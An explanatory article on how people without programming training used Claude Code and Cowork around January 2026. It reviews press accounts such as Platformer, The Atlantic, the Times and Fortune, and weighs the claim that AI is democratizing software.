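# Non-programmers and Claude Code in January 2026: the claim that AI democratizes software

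## What Claude Code is and how someone who cannot program uses it

Claude Code is a program from the American AI company Anthropic that writes, runs and repairs software on a user's computer in response to requests in ordinary language. Anthropic released it in 2025 for professional developers. Around the turn of 2026, people who had never learned to program began using it to make websites, phone apps and small tools for their own work, and many journalists took this as a sign that making software was becoming possible for everyone. Judging that claim requires understanding what the tool does and what the user still has to do.

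### Source code, terminals and agents

Software begins as source code, which is text files of instructions in a formal language such as Python or JavaScript. One missing bracket can keep a program from starting, and a program that starts may still do the wrong thing. Programmers therefore write some code, run it, find out what went wrong, change it and repeat. Much of this happens in a terminal, a text window where the user types commands instead of clicking on icons. Beginners had to learn the language, the commands and how to read error messages more or less at once, before they had a working program.

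From late 2022, chatbots such as ChatGPT could write code on request, but only as text in a browser window. The user still had to save the code in the right file, install whatever else the program needed, run it, and copy any error message back to the chatbot.

A coding agent can act on a computer itself. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that it does this through tools, which let the model (the AI system that produces the text) open and edit files, run commands and search the web. Without tools, the model can only answer in words. Claude Code is the software around the model, which developers call a harness. It supplies the tools and returns the result of each action so that the model can choose the next one. Anthropic can put a new model into the same harness, so a model release can change what Claude Code is good for even when the harness changes little.

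### One request from start to finish

Suppose a freelance translator wants a page for logging working hours and adding them up by client. The translator opens Claude Code in a folder and describes the page in a sentence or two. Claude Code can read the files in that folder but needs permission for files elsewhere.

Anthropic says the agent then gathers context, takes action and verifies the results, repeating these phases until the job is finished. If the folder holds last year's spreadsheet of hours, the agent can read it to learn the clients' names. For a larger job, the user can first switch to plan mode, in which the agent examines the project and proposes a plan without changing the source files. With the model released in November 2025, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the agent began plan mode by asking clarifying questions, then wrote its plan to a file that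 the user could edit. The questions help someone who has never written a specification. A translator may not think to mention how to round part of an hour, but can answer when asked.

Next the agent writes the code and runs it. If the program fails, the model receives the error message as text, looks for the cause, edits the code and tries again. Anthropic illustrates the cycle with a request to fix failing tests, which are small programs that check whether other code gives the right result. The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for and reads the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again. It can chain dozens of such actions, and the user can interrupt at any point. When it finishes, it reports in plain language, and the translator opens the new page in a browser.

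Anthropic's product page, *Claude Code*, still described the tool in May 2026 as asking for permission by default before it changed files or ran commands. This is a weak check for someone who cannot read code, because they have little basis for telling a harmless command from one that deletes the wrong files. Anthropic has since changed the default, and in current versions a separate automatic classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the user. Claude Code also saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can undo the edits. It cannot undo changes it has made to outside systems, such as an online database.

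Beginners used to get stuck in the middle of this sequence, where they had to write valid code, know the commands and understand the errors. The agent now does all of this, so the user's remaining work comes mostly before and after.

The first difficulty is installing Claude Code. Anthropic's *Terminal guide*, written for people who have never opened a terminal, tells them to paste in one line, wait while nothing visible happens, and then type "claude". It also covers many problems they may run into. For example, the computer may fail to find the command because the new program's folder is missing from the list of places it searches. Another problem is that Windows has two command-line programs that look alike but take different commands. People can avoid the terminal by using the desktop app, which has included Claude Code since November 2025.

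The user has to describe the goal well. Anthropic advises beginners to report what they see, such as a blank screen after someone enters the wrong login details, instead of writing "fix the bug". Anyone can do that, but in the September 2025 version of the same guide, Anthropic also told beginners to break complex tasks into steps, and its example started with a database table and an API endpoint (an address at which one program can request data from another). Few people without training would know to ask for either. On long projects, early instructions can also get lost, because the model can hold only a limited amount of text at a time and Claude Code condenses the conversation when that space fills up. The user has to notice when the agent has dropped a rule, or put lasting rules in a file that Claude Code reads at the start of every session.

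Someone must then decide whether the result is right. The agent can check that the page loads and that its tests pass, but the translator must judge whether the totals match what he or she would put on an invoice.

### Vibe coding

Working like this without ever looking at the code is called vibe coding, a term the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined in February 2025 in a post on the social network X. Karpathy (2025) described talking to an AI code editor called Cursor, accepting every change unread and pasting error messages back in without comment, which usually fixed the errors. If a bug persisted, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. He judged the method "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". Unlike a non-programmer, he could have read the code.

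By December 2025, Karpathy's view was less guarded. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, he called vibe coding "something anyone can do" and described Claude Code as a little spirit that "lives" on the user's computer.

By then many people were using "vibe coding" for any programming with AI. The software author Martin Fowler (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, wants to keep the term for its narrow sense. When professionals let an AI write all their code but still review it and care about its structure, he calls that agentic programming. Evidence about one practice does not easily apply to the other, because an engineer who has not typed a line of code for six months may still be catching the agent's mistakes, while a person who cannot read the code will catch only those that show when the software is used. Fowler thinks vibe coding suits disposable software used by its author or by a close group who understand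 and accept the risks.

### A personal website in about an hour

In January 2026, the journalist Casey Newton published one of the most detailed accounts by a self-described non-technical user, *The project that turned me into a Claude Code believer*, in his technology newsletter, Platformer. He disclosed at the top of the column that his boyfriend works at Anthropic.

In 2025 Kevin Roose, Newton's co-host on the podcast Hard Fork, vibe coded him a simple app for maintaining a hot tub, but Newton gave up on it in frustration after a few days. This time Newton wanted to replace his personal website, a static page that cost him almost $200 a year with the website builder Squarespace. He opened Claude Code in a terminal and asked for a site that was bold and a little dramatic, with hints of pixel art, a short bio and links to his projects.

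Claude Code produced a working prototype within a couple of minutes. It had Newton's name and a menu in a pixelated font, a space for a photograph and a first draft of the bio. Over the next hour he asked in plain English for links to his social media profiles, the photograph, an animated loading screen, a subscription box, a Spotify playlist and a feed of his latest posts. He also had Claude Code pull in recent Platformer stories and podcast episodes so that the page would stay up to date. He then published the site for free through the hosting service Netlify and cancelled Squarespace.

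The hour does not include some earlier preparation. Newton's boyfriend had installed Claude Code for him over the holidays and recommended the terminal program. From an earlier project, a phone app that took about 30 minutes, Newton already had an account on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and the browser permissions that Claude needed. He had also built his first website in 1998 with Microsoft FrontPage, made several more since, and knew basic HTML, the markup language of web pages. He could not program, but he knew what a website consists of and that it needs a host.

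A week later, in Platformer's *Claude Code for writers*, he described some of the difficulties. Claude had regularly made "strange choices and outright errors" that he had to correct, and he did not understand the underlying code at all. Adding a blog took half a day because the agent had to work slowly through various online services in his browser, asking permission at every step. In another project, Claude Code took less than half an hour to export 818 editions of Platformer into text files and make them searchable by question.

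A personal website is a nearly ideal first project. Most faults are visible on the screen, the owner is the best judge of whether it looks right, and a mistake does little harm. The searchable archive is harder to check because an answer that misses a relevant column looks the same as a complete one.

How much a user needs to know also depends on the request. In *Building Websites with Claude Code*, Leon Furze (2026) started with a folder containing two of his own e-books on teaching AI ethics. He asked for a site built with Astro, a toolkit for making websites, and ready for GitHub and the hosting company Cloudflare. The agent frequently asked for permission and produced a version he called passable. Furze wrote in plain English, as Newton had, but he named the technology he wanted, whereas Newton's opening request was almost entirely about appearance.

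### From a terminal prototype to Cowork

Claude Code began in the terminal, which is awkward for newcomers, because a terminal program took the least work to build. Boris Cherny joined Anthropic in September 2024 and wanted to learn to use its API, which lets other programs call its models. He told Newton in Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer* that working in the terminal spared him from designing an interface. In an early trial, he asked Claude what music he was listening to, and it wrote a few lines of AppleScript, a language Cherny does not know, to open his music player and find out. When he released the tool inside the company, 20 percent of Anthropic's engineers used it on the first day.

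Anthropic first released Claude Code to the public as a limited research preview on 24 February 2025. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* described it as a way for developers to hand over "substantial engineering tasks" from the terminal. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) noted the release that day in a post of the same title. Anthropic made Claude Code generally available on 22 May, with *Introducing Claude 4* (2025).

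Newton used Claude Opus 4.5, which came out on 24 November 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*). Anthropic reported that the model scored higher than any human candidate on the company's two-hour take-home test for performance engineering applicants. OpenAI and Google had also released strong coding models within the previous week. *November Inflection* (Fowler, 2026) treats the combination of Opus 4.5 and Claude Code as a turning point. It quotes Willison's explanation that a model gets slightly better and crosses an invisible line, beyond which it can solve many harder coding problems. Stronger models have since replaced Opus 4.5, and Claude Fable 5.2 is now Anthropic's most capable generally available model for technical work.

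Subscriptions limit how much a person can use Claude in any five hours and in any week. After the new model came out, Anthropic doubled both limits for individual subscribers from 25 to 31 December, according to its *Holiday 2025 Usage Promotion* (2025). The offer covered Claude Code and was open to new customers. Newton attributed his own curiosity to the enthusiasm he saw on social media over the holidays. It is hard to say how much of the surge came from the better model and how much from people having a week off with doubled limits.

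Claude Code required payment. The Pro plan cost $20 a month, and the Max plans cost $100 for five times as much use or $200 for twenty times as much. A year of Pro at the monthly rate came to $240, a little more than the Squarespace subscription Newton had cancelled, but a subscriber could work on as many projects as the usage caps allowed.

On 12 January 2026 Anthropic introduced Cowork, a version of Claude Code for people who are not developers. The company had expected developers to use Claude Code for coding. They did, then "quickly began using it for almost everything else" (Anthropic, *Cowork*, 2026). Willison had argued for some time that Claude Code was a general agent disguised as a developer tool, able to help with anything that code or terminal commands can do, provided the user knew how to ask (*First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, 2026).

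Cowork runs on the same foundations as Claude Code, inside Anthropic's desktop app. The user picks a folder and sets a task. Claude makes a plan, reports its progress as it carries the plan out, and asks before taking any significant action. The user can queue more tasks while it works. Anthropic's examples were sorting a downloads folder, turning screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses, and drafting a report from scattered notes. None of these tasks produces software, and Anthropic pitched Cowork as the more approachable form for "non-coding tasks". Its popularity is therefore better evidence that office workers want an agent than that they want to make programs.

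At first only Max subscribers with a Mac could use Cowork. Anthropic opened it to Pro subscribers on 16 January, Team and Enterprise plans on 23 January, and Windows users on 10 February. Dan Shipper, who runs the subscription service Every, told Axios that he could work in only one folder at a time and found the interface a little confusing (*Anthropic's viral new work tool wrote itself*, 2026).

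Anthropic's engineers built Cowork with Claude Code in about a week and a half, according to Felix Rieseberg, a member of the team. Cherny said that Claude Code had written all of the code. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork was built in under two weeks using Claude Code* adds that the team had explored ideas and made some prototypes beforehand. Rieseberg also said that the team had spent more time on product and architecture decisions than on writing individual lines of code. Professional engineers made those decisions, so the project is an example of agentic programming in Fowler's sense, and its speed is weak evidence of how fast a newcomer could build something of that size.

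## What the press reported in January 2026

Newton's column came early in a month of coverage. Large American publications ran stories about people who had made software with Claude Code without knowing how to program, and several journalists tried it themselves. Later articles repeated a few anecdotes and one pair of traffic figures from earlier ones but left out some of the qualifications.

### Early reports from the technology world

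On 7 January 2026, in *Anthropic's "infinite vibe coding machine"*, Axios called an easy coding tool "a game changer for the 99% of people" who had so far depended on other people's software. The 99% roughly means everyone who is not a programmer, and describes who might benefit rather than who was using Claude Code. Dan Shipper of Every told Axios that as recently as early summer 2025 a user still had to understand a program's architecture, and perhaps look at the code. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, saw a noticeable improvement in the models but not a huge change. She thought the real catalyst was the winter holiday, which gave people time to set up Claude and experiment. Axios added that a working prototype is very different from a secure product, and that turning one into the other often still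 takes real programming skills.

Two days later Newton and Roose presented their holiday projects on Hard Fork, a New York Times podcast, in the episode *Grok's Undressing Scandal + Claude Code Capers + Casey Busts a Reddit Hoax* (2026). According to The Applied AI Observer's *Journalists Learn to Vibe Code* (2026), Roose had rebuilt his own website in 20 minutes. In about two hours he had also made Stash, a replacement for Pocket, a discontinued service for saving web articles to read later. Stash had a browser extension and a mobile app. On the morning of the recording he asked Claude to make Stash read articles aloud, and five minutes later the feature worked. Roose cannot code, but he writes about technology for a living and had made his first vibe-coded app almost a year before.

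The Atlantic's *Move Over, ChatGPT* (2026) followed in the days after 12 January and mentions that Anthropic had released Cowork that Monday. Most of the users it describes were founders and executives. Alex Lieberman, a co-founder of the media company Morning Brew, had made a web app that computed statistics from nearly a million of his text messages, such as how often he wrote "lol" and whom he had stopped answering. Sara Du, who founded the AI start-up Ando, had Claude Code find all the property listings she had texted in the past month and put them in a table. Annika Lewis, the head of a crypto foundation who described herself as "fairly nontechnical", had built a tool that scans her fridge and suggests recipes, and wanted it to order her groceries next.

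The writer, who had no professional programming experience, made a personal website within minutes of installing Claude Code and at least a dozen projects over the next few days. One was a news feed that picked articles based on past reading. On the first evening, the writer used up the subscription's allowance twice.

Only one project in this coverage seems to have been audited. Andrew Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, gave Claude Code the raw data from an old paper of his on voting by mail. In about an hour, it replicated his findings and wrote a full paper with charts and a literature review. A doctoral student at UCLA then audited the result. Hall and the student concluded that it contained only a few minor errors of the kind a human might make, though they called this judgment subjective. Hall already knew what the data showed, so he would have noticed a wrong answer, whereas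 Lieberman had no earlier count of his messages to compare with.

The Atlantic's writer was excited about Claude Code but reported that it had "seemingly yet to take off outside Silicon Valley", because it was harder to set up than ChatGPT and cost at least $20 a month. The non-programmers using it were product managers, salespeople and designers who also worked in Silicon Valley. Some of the uses being shared probably also required technical knowledge. For example, Claude Code can monitor a plant's soil moisture and leaf temperature, but this takes the right equipment and more than just starting the program. Lieberman thought the moment was bigger than the arrival of ChatGPT, but that the rest of the world had not yet noticed.

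### The Wall Street Journal and its traffic figures

On 17 January, Olson (2026) wrote in The Wall Street Journal's *Claude Is Taking the AI World by Storm* that the enthusiasm had spread that month "even to non-engineers". He wrote that many people were posting on social media about building their first program without having learned to code.

Olson named none of these people. The users he did name were Malte Ubl, chief technology officer of the web-hosting company Vercel; Andrew Duca, who runs a tax-software company and has been coding since middle school; and Tobias Lütke, chief executive of Shopify and also a programmer. Lütke had used Claude Code to build software for analyzing a recent MRI scan. The social media posts are good evidence that some people without training succeeded, but poor evidence of how often, because someone who tries and gives up has little reason to post about it.

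Olson also reported the only usage figures in this coverage that came from outside Anthropic. According to Similarweb, a market intelligence company, Claude's total web audience in December 2025 was more than double what it had been a year earlier. Sensor Tower, another market intelligence company, found that Claude's daily unique visitors on desktop were 12 percent higher so far in January than in December.

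Both figures cover Claude as a whole, including the ordinary chatbot, and neither separates programmers from other people. They may also exclude much of the activity Olson was writing about, since people can use Claude Code in a terminal without visiting Claude's website. The doubling took twelve months, and Opus 4.5 was available for only the last five or six weeks. The 12 percent figure covers the right period, but many people who use Claude at work are away during the December holidays, so some increase in January was likely anyway.

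*How Claude Reset the AI Race*, published that month in Intelligencer, part of New York magazine, traced the excitement to the users of X "who set the agenda in AI" and opened with programmers' reactions there. It observed that many workplaces had struggled to use AI productively and that programming was the clearest exception. It also quoted Karpathy's list of what a programmer now had to master, which included subagents, permissions, hooks and slash commands. A beginner can do without most of these, but the list suggests how far a professional's use of such tools differs from simply typing a request.

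### Users outside the technology industry

The New York Times had better evidence in *This AI tool is going viral. Five ways people are using it*, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted. The January article, published shortly after the holidays, profiled five people, none of whom worked in software. One had downloaded Claude Code that Monday and was waiting for a university semester to start in two weeks.

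Sam Hindes, an assistant principal at a school for autistic children in Melbourne, has four children under nine. He wanted to sort his three daughters' laundry without asking them whose clothes were whose, so he built a program and trained it with photographs of each girl's clothes. When he holds a T-shirt up to his laptop camera, the program identifies its owner. The project took less than an hour. Hindes had tried to teach himself coding several times but never kept at it. His next project was a program to lead the girls through their morning routine like a game.

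Rob Stephenson, an art and architecture photographer in New York, used Claude Code to make a website with an interactive map of his photographs and sound recordings from each borough. He had imagined something like it for a couple of years but assumed it would cost thousands of dollars. The basic site took about a day, and he then added features he had not planned, such as a dark mode and a shuffle button. When Claude Code could not solve a problem, he asked Google's chatbot Gemini how to approach it.

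Chris Roberts, an assistant prosecuting attorney in St. Louis, made AlertAssist, a phone app that texts many contacts at once in an emergency. He called its design "very basic, but it works". Roberts built the app with Claude Code and Cursor in August 2025, about three months before Opus 4.5 came out, which suggests that some non-programmers could finish an app before the new model and the holiday surge.

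Anne Haubo Dyhrberg, who teaches finance at the University of Delaware, had wanted a stock-trading simulator for her class since the pandemic. She had asked her husband, a software engineer, about it, but the task had seemed too daunting. With Claude Code she had a working demonstration within two hours, and she then built five trading scenarios that present students with different problems. No class had used the simulator yet when the Times spoke to her.

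Joe Bacus owns a welding and metal fabrication business in St. Louis with three other people and cannot afford office staff. He built an assistant that connects to his calendar, spreadsheets and email, and helps him write estimates, track jobs and keep contracts in order. Bacus described himself as a skilled laborer who had barely passed high school, and said he had spent the past few months teaching himself to build such tools. Hindes and Haubo Dyhrberg had something working within an hour or two, and Stephenson in about a day.

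These cases show that people far from Silicon Valley could make things they wanted and would otherwise have gone without. But the Times chose them to illustrate uses, so the five successes don't show how often such projects succeed. The article's only judgment of each program comes from the person who made it. That is enough for the laundry sorter, because Hindes notices at once if it names the wrong daughter, but Roberts might learn only during an emergency that a message had not gone out.

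Anthropic told the Times that Claude Code had seen record growth over the previous two weeks, but shared no data. The article does not specify whether users, subscriptions or revenue had grown, and professional developers could account for most of the growth in any of the three. Olson also reported that people expected Anthropic to go public that year, which gave the company a reason to publicize good news.

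### What Hard Fork's listeners made

On 9 January Newton and Roose asked their listeners what they were building. A week later, in *Jonathan Haidt Strikes Again + What You Vibecoded + An Update on the Forkiverse* (2026), they read out some of their favorite answers.

A listener called Gina, who had never vibe coded before, made herself a website in two and a half to three hours. A hidden key combination made it look like a MySpace profile from the 1990s. Sarah Haggard wanted a list of the books she owned so that her husband wouldn't buy her duplicates. The list grew into a public website that has user accounts and recommends books based on the visitor's mood. David Phillips turned his family's Christmas letter into a text adventure in the style of Zork, an early computer game his stepfather had worked on.

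Faye Bell, who sells wallpaper to interior designers, made a calculator that tells her clients how much they need for a wall and draws the layout. She used to do this by hand for each client in Photoshop or InDesign. A father named Simon needed to replace the handles on 70 kitchen doors and drawers and offered his four children a dollar for each handle. They had lost interest in the job before, so he made a web app with a leaderboard. The family finished the job, with one son, Ben, replacing 44 handles and another child, Vic, replacing none.

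A professional would probably never have built Simon's leaderboard, and Bell wanted to avoid paying a software provider for her calculator. But the stories are weak evidence about the general public. They came from people who listen to a technology podcast, had just heard its hosts praise the tool, and had something to show. The hosts then picked their favorites. It is also unclear how many of the listeners were beginners. Bell had no coding experience. Gina had never vibe coded, but she may have known how to write code, and the hosts gave no background for Phillips or Simon.

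Their favorite among the small-business owners was a welder named Joe. He had built an MCP server, a connector that lets Claude work with other programs, and used it to track jobs, prepare estimates and organize contracts. He had also connected Claude to his 3D modeling software, which helped him write complex programs for computer-controlled cutting machines. Other agents produced a weekly list of job leads in his area. Joe wrote that he had built his own business infrastructure "despite having zero formal training and a high school education".

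Joe is almost certainly Joe Bacus, since the trade, the tool, the months of self-teaching and the remark about high school all match. On 19 January, *The Claude Code Moment* (Fabisevich, 2026) retold the story from the podcast, describing him as a man with a CNC milling business. Someone who came across all three accounts might think they described three different tradesmen, but they were probably all about the same man. He was also better prepared than "no experience programming" suggests, since his work already involved programs for cutting machines.

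Fabisevich saw the same thing at Pursuit, a training program for people on low incomes where he volunteers. He argued that directing an agent has little to do with writing code and requires only clear thinking, creativity and critical judgment. His students do seem to have gained a great deal, but they spent nine months and hundreds of hours learning with the help of teachers, which is different from spending an evening alone with Claude Code.

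The hosts also suggested that Anthropic was having trouble keeping up with demand, which is consistent with the company's statement about growth but doesn't quantify it. Roose had released a public version of Stash that exposed his login credentials for several websites, and he had to ask Claude to remove them. He had seen that the app worked, but he would not have noticed the leak by using it. When someone on X asked whether Stash could handle a collection of saved posts, Roose replied that he had no idea what it would do.

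### Fortune and the date of the launch

On 24 January Fortune published *Anthropic's head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders* (Nolan, 2026), an interview with Boris Cherny. His examples of how people used Cowork were office work and research. He used it to manage projects, for instance by having it message colleagues who had not updated a shared spreadsheet, and he had heard of a researcher who used it to search museum archives for collections of baskets. Cherny said that Anthropic made consumer products but that "the focus is enterprise", and he listed Uber, Netflix, Spotify and Salesforce among the businesses that used Claude Code.

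Nolan repeated Olson's traffic figures and presented them as a result of Claude Code's viral moment, a connection that Olson had not made. She also left out his comparison with the previous month and said only that visitors were "up 12% globally year-to-date". A reader could easily mistake that for growth over a whole year.

The account of the tomato plants also changed from one report to the next. Cherny told Olson about a person who pointed a webcam at some tomatoes and had Claude Code watch them grow, but didn't say whether that person could program. The Atlantic's writer used a tomato plant as the example of a project that takes more than starting Claude Code. Nolan later listed monitoring tomato plants among the things that users "without any programming background" had done.

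The articles also disagree about when Claude Code came out. The Atlantic put the release in early 2025 and the Times put it in May 2025. Both dates are defensible, since the first matches the limited preview and the second the general release. Nolan gave February 2024, which is a year too early and before Cherny joined Anthropic.

Nolan attributed the idea of democratization to technology companies, which argue that their tools will let people with few technical skills build products. She left open whether that would happen or whether a once stable profession would slowly erode.

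### How The Week put its article together

In The Week, Theara Coleman (2026) expressed the idea in her own voice. She wrote in *Claude Code: the viral AI coding app making a splash in tech* that by simplifying the writing of code, the tool "hints at a more democratized digital era". Her article, published in the last two weeks of January, quoted Olson's piece of 17 January and repeated The Atlantic's statement that Claude Code's popularity had exploded "late last month", meaning December.

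The Week specializes in summarizing other publications' journalism, and Coleman credited three of them for most of her material. She relied on the Journal for the description of an AI that operates autonomously, the origin of Cowork, and the engineers' mixture of awe and sadness. Her account of the surge over the winter break, the list of uses, and the tool's weaknesses came from The Atlantic. Her last paragraph, on software developers' hopes and fears, came from Intelligencer.

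Coleman seems to have had a fourth source, the Times. She wrote that people with little or no coding experience could "build their own websites, programs and apps", and called this a trend known as vibecoding. The Times had used the same wording, including the unusual spelling of vibe coding as one word. Coleman also followed the Times in dating the tool to May. She did not name the newspaper or mention any of its five users, although they would have been her best evidence for a more democratic era.

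Nothing in the Journal or The Atlantic matches the phrase about that era, so it is best read as Coleman's own interpretation. She kept The Atlantic's warnings that Claude Code sometimes gets stuck on complicated programming and occasionally fails at simple tasks. But her interpretation also depends on omitting the magazine's remarks that the tool had seemingly not spread beyond Silicon Valley, that it could be intimidating to set up, and that some of the listed uses probably required technical knowledge. Those remarks matter more to a claim about democratization because they concern who can use the tool, not how well it works.

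The Atlantic reported that "one executive" had used Claude Code to make a viewer for his MRI scan, and Olson identified him as Lütke, a chief executive who can program. Coleman later called him "one user" in a paragraph about the many uses that "engineers and noncoders alike" had found, which left readers unable to tell that he was an executive or that he could program.

### Scientific American's trial

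Deni Ellis Béchard's article for Scientific American, *Software is becoming something you speak into existence*, came out at the very end of January or a little later. It cites a Fortune report on how much of Anthropic's code AI now writes, probably Nolan's *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, which appeared on 29 January. Béchard compared the arrival of Claude Code with those of Excel and GarageBand, and wrote that Claude Code was the first tool of its kind to get the "anybody-can-do-this feeling" right.

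Béchard based this on his own experience. He had tried other vibe-coding products, including Windsurf and Replit, and had often got stuck on problems that better coders could easily have solved. With Claude Code he made several websites, some with interactive 3D presentations. Whenever something went wrong, he described the problem and Claude Code fixed it. His success after struggling with earlier tools is fairly good evidence that the tools had improved. It is weaker evidence that anybody can make software this way, because he had years of practice at asking AI for it.

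He was also the fourth journalist in this coverage to make a website with Claude Code, after Newton, Roose and The Atlantic's writer. All four explain things clearly in writing for a living, which is good preparation for instructing an agent.

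## The claim that programming is being democratized, and the case against it

Theara Coleman wrote in The Week of "a more democratized digital era" without explaining what she meant by "democratized". People in this debate use the word in at least three senses, and an argument about one sense may not apply to another.

### Access, equality and control

"Democratized" most often refers to access, meaning that more people can make software than before. Equality is the stronger claim that people can make software on equal terms, so that a welder with a good idea gets about as far as an engineer would. Control concerns whether people govern the tools they depend on or someone else can change them, raise their price or withdraw them. Access can grow without the other two, just as cheap air travel let far more people fly without making them pilots or giving them a say in the timetable.

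Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, told a Fortune conference in June 2026 that the tool "is democratizing people's ability to write software" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’*). By this he meant access. He said that 50 million people in the world could code in the past, and that now everyone in the room could. *Vibe coding for clinicians* (2026) uses the word in the same sense, and offers doctors without technical training a framework for making their own software responsibly.

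None of these proponents promises equality. Fabisevich thinks employers will come to assume that applicants can use AI, as they now assume that applicants can use Excel. But he expects some people to be much more skilled with AI than others, just as some have mastered Excel while others use it as "a glorified table".

*Apps and programming* (Matuschak, 2026), a talk at MIT, is mainly about control. Andy Matuschak, who designs and programs experimental software, recalls an early hope that everyone would have software tuned to their own purposes. Instead, people got finished apps with only the settings developers chose to offer, and programming was left to a "specialist priesthood". He hopes coding agents will loosen both constraints. Ben Werdmuller, who writes about technology for newsrooms and non-profits, also cares about control but fears that they will reduce it.

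### The printing press, Excel and GarageBand

Cherny supports the claim largely with history. He told the conference that before Gutenberg's press of the 1440s, about 10 percent of Europeans were literate, and lords and kings employed scribes to read and write. The press made books a hundred times cheaper, and within five decades more literature had appeared than in the previous thousand years. Education took a couple of hundred years to adapt, but literacy rose. He argued that the Renaissance, the Reformation and the Industrial Revolution all depended on this. The Renaissance, however, had begun in Italy before the press existed.

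Cherny had made the same comparison on a podcast in February, where he also predicted that the job title "software engineer" would start to go away. Munis (2026) reported in *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’* that Cherny said scribes who no longer had to copy books could spend their time on work they liked better, such as binding and illustrating. Munis pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg had been fond of the same metaphor for social media, and that the printing press also brought a new era of propaganda. Cherny himself mentioned the religious wars that followed it. These objections concern what wide access may do and don't address whether access is widening.

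The comparison is also weak because the press made copying cheap, whereas copying software has cost almost nothing for decades and Claude Code makes writing it cheap. A user who cannot read code is therefore more like someone who dictates a letter to a scribe and has to trust that it says the right thing than like a newly literate reader. More people can get software written this way, but they have not learned to read code.

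Cherny, speaking to Platformer, compared coding agents to the tractor, which spread slowly. An Iowan built the first one in the 1890s, but tractors did not outnumber horses on American farms until the 1960s. Tractors were expensive, farmers needed training to use them, and the early ones suited only some crops. He thinks coding agents face similar obstacles but will get past them much faster.

Deni Ellis Béchard chose more recent examples in Scientific American. With Microsoft's Excel, released in 1985, accountants no longer had to work out every value in a spreadsheet by hand on paper. Apple's GarageBand made music production widely available in 2004.

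GarageBand and Excel suggest different futures for software made by non-programmers. A bad song made in GarageBand harms nobody, and its maker can hear that it is bad. A wrong formula in a spreadsheet can go unnoticed for years while people make decisions based on its totals. Excel is the more useful comparison because researchers have spent decades studying what happens when people without training write formulas.

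### Software that was never worth a programmer's wage

The economic argument for wider access is that software is expensive to make, so developers need many customers and build what many customers want. A program that would help only one family or one small firm does not get made, however useful it would be to them.

The software engineer Addy Osmani made this argument about companies in *The Efficiency Paradox* (2025). He wrote that every company has ideas for internal tools that nobody built because the benefit never justified the cost. His example is a tool that would have taken two weeks to build and now takes three hours. He expects cheaper software to lead to far more of it, an effect known as the Jevons paradox.

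Suppose the owner of a small workshop wants a program that would save two hours of paperwork a month, and values their time at $30 an hour. Fabisevich reports that graduates of the training program where he volunteers earn an average of $85,000 a year in technology jobs, or about $41 an hour. Suppose a programmer at that wage would need a week to write the program, and the owner could write it with Claude Code in six hours.

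| | Hired programmer | Owner with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of making the program | 40 hours × $41 = $1,640 | 6 hours × $30 = $180 |
| Subscription | None | $20 a month |
| Net saving each month | $60 | $40 |
| Time to recover the cost | About 27 months | 4.5 months |

The real gap would be wider, because a freelancer or agency charges more than a junior employee's hourly wage. But if the owner has to spend an hour a month fixing the program, the saving falls to $10 and the cost takes 18 months to recover. At two hours a month, the owner loses money. A hired programmer's repairs would cost even more per hour.

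The sums are even smaller for a family. Simon, the Hard Fork listener with the leaderboard, had put up $70 in rewards, less than two hours of a programmer's time would cost.

Cherny advises companies to compare the cost of Claude Code with what an engineer would have charged for the same work. That makes sense for a company that would otherwise have hired one. *The A.I. Disruption Has Arrived, and It Sure Is Fun* (Sippey, 2026) quotes a similar estimate by Paul Ford, a former chief executive of a software services firm, who would have paid someone else $25,000 to redo his messy personal website. But Simon would never have hired anyone, so the value of his leaderboard is whatever it was worth to his family. Counting an engineer's fee as savings for people like him would greatly overstate the value of what they made.

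### Knowing what to ask for

The programmer Jason Gorman doubts that writing code was ever the main obstacle. In a passage that Willison (2025) quoted that December, Gorman wrote that the hard part is turning vague and contradictory human thinking into something logically precise, or "knowing exactly what to ask for". Programmers had to do this with punch cards, COBOL and Visual Basic, he argued, and people who prompt an AI still do.

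For example, somebody has to decide how a wallpaper calculator like Faye Bell's handles windows and patterns that must line up from one strip to the next. A wallpaper seller knows those rules better than most programmers do, but may never have had to state them all.

*Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026) gives Gorman some support. The researchers asked 100 students to recreate small web applications by describing them to an AI, trying out the result and asking for changes. The students never saw the code. Those who did better on a computer science test tended to make better applications (a correlation of 0.39), as did better writers (0.29). The correlation with computer science scores held after the researchers controlled for general cognitive skills.

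So knowledge of computing helped people who were not writing any code. But a correlation of 0.39 accounts for only about 15 percent of the variation in scores, so many students could have known little computer science and still done well. In earlier research that the study describes, beginners' success depended on how much information their prompts contained and hardly at all on technical vocabulary. Rewording a failed request without adding information rarely helped. These findings fit Gorman's account of the difficulty, but they suggest that a beginner can overcome it without learning the jargon.

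Douglas Schmidt, a dean of computing at the American university William & Mary, takes the opposite view. Schmidt argues that language models are turning computational thinking itself into a widely available utility, open to "anyone who can describe a problem in plain language". Gorman could reply that describing the problem is what people find hard. Schmidt's argument is more convincing if the AI helps with the description, as Claude Code does when it asks questions before making a plan.

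Another answer is that many people outside software already have the skill. The developer Rockford Lhotka (2026) calls it systems thinking and does not expect AI to replace it soon. He sees it in his neighbor, a carpenter and contractor who manages building codes, budgets, subcontractors and material deliveries, and finds it missing in quite a few programmers. If he is right, coding agents would shift the advantage from people who know a programming language to people who think clearly about how things fit together. That would widen access without putting everyone on equal terms.

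*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a Romanian professor of primary education who had no background in software development. Working from a written specification, she got the app she wanted, although Google's tool made significant mistakes. The specification, the AI's replies and the app were all in Romanian, so she did not need English either. The study concludes that almost anybody can vibe code. One success by someone already skilled with AI tools cannot establish that, but it does show that a person who cannot write a program can still specify one well.

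### A demonstration and a maintained product

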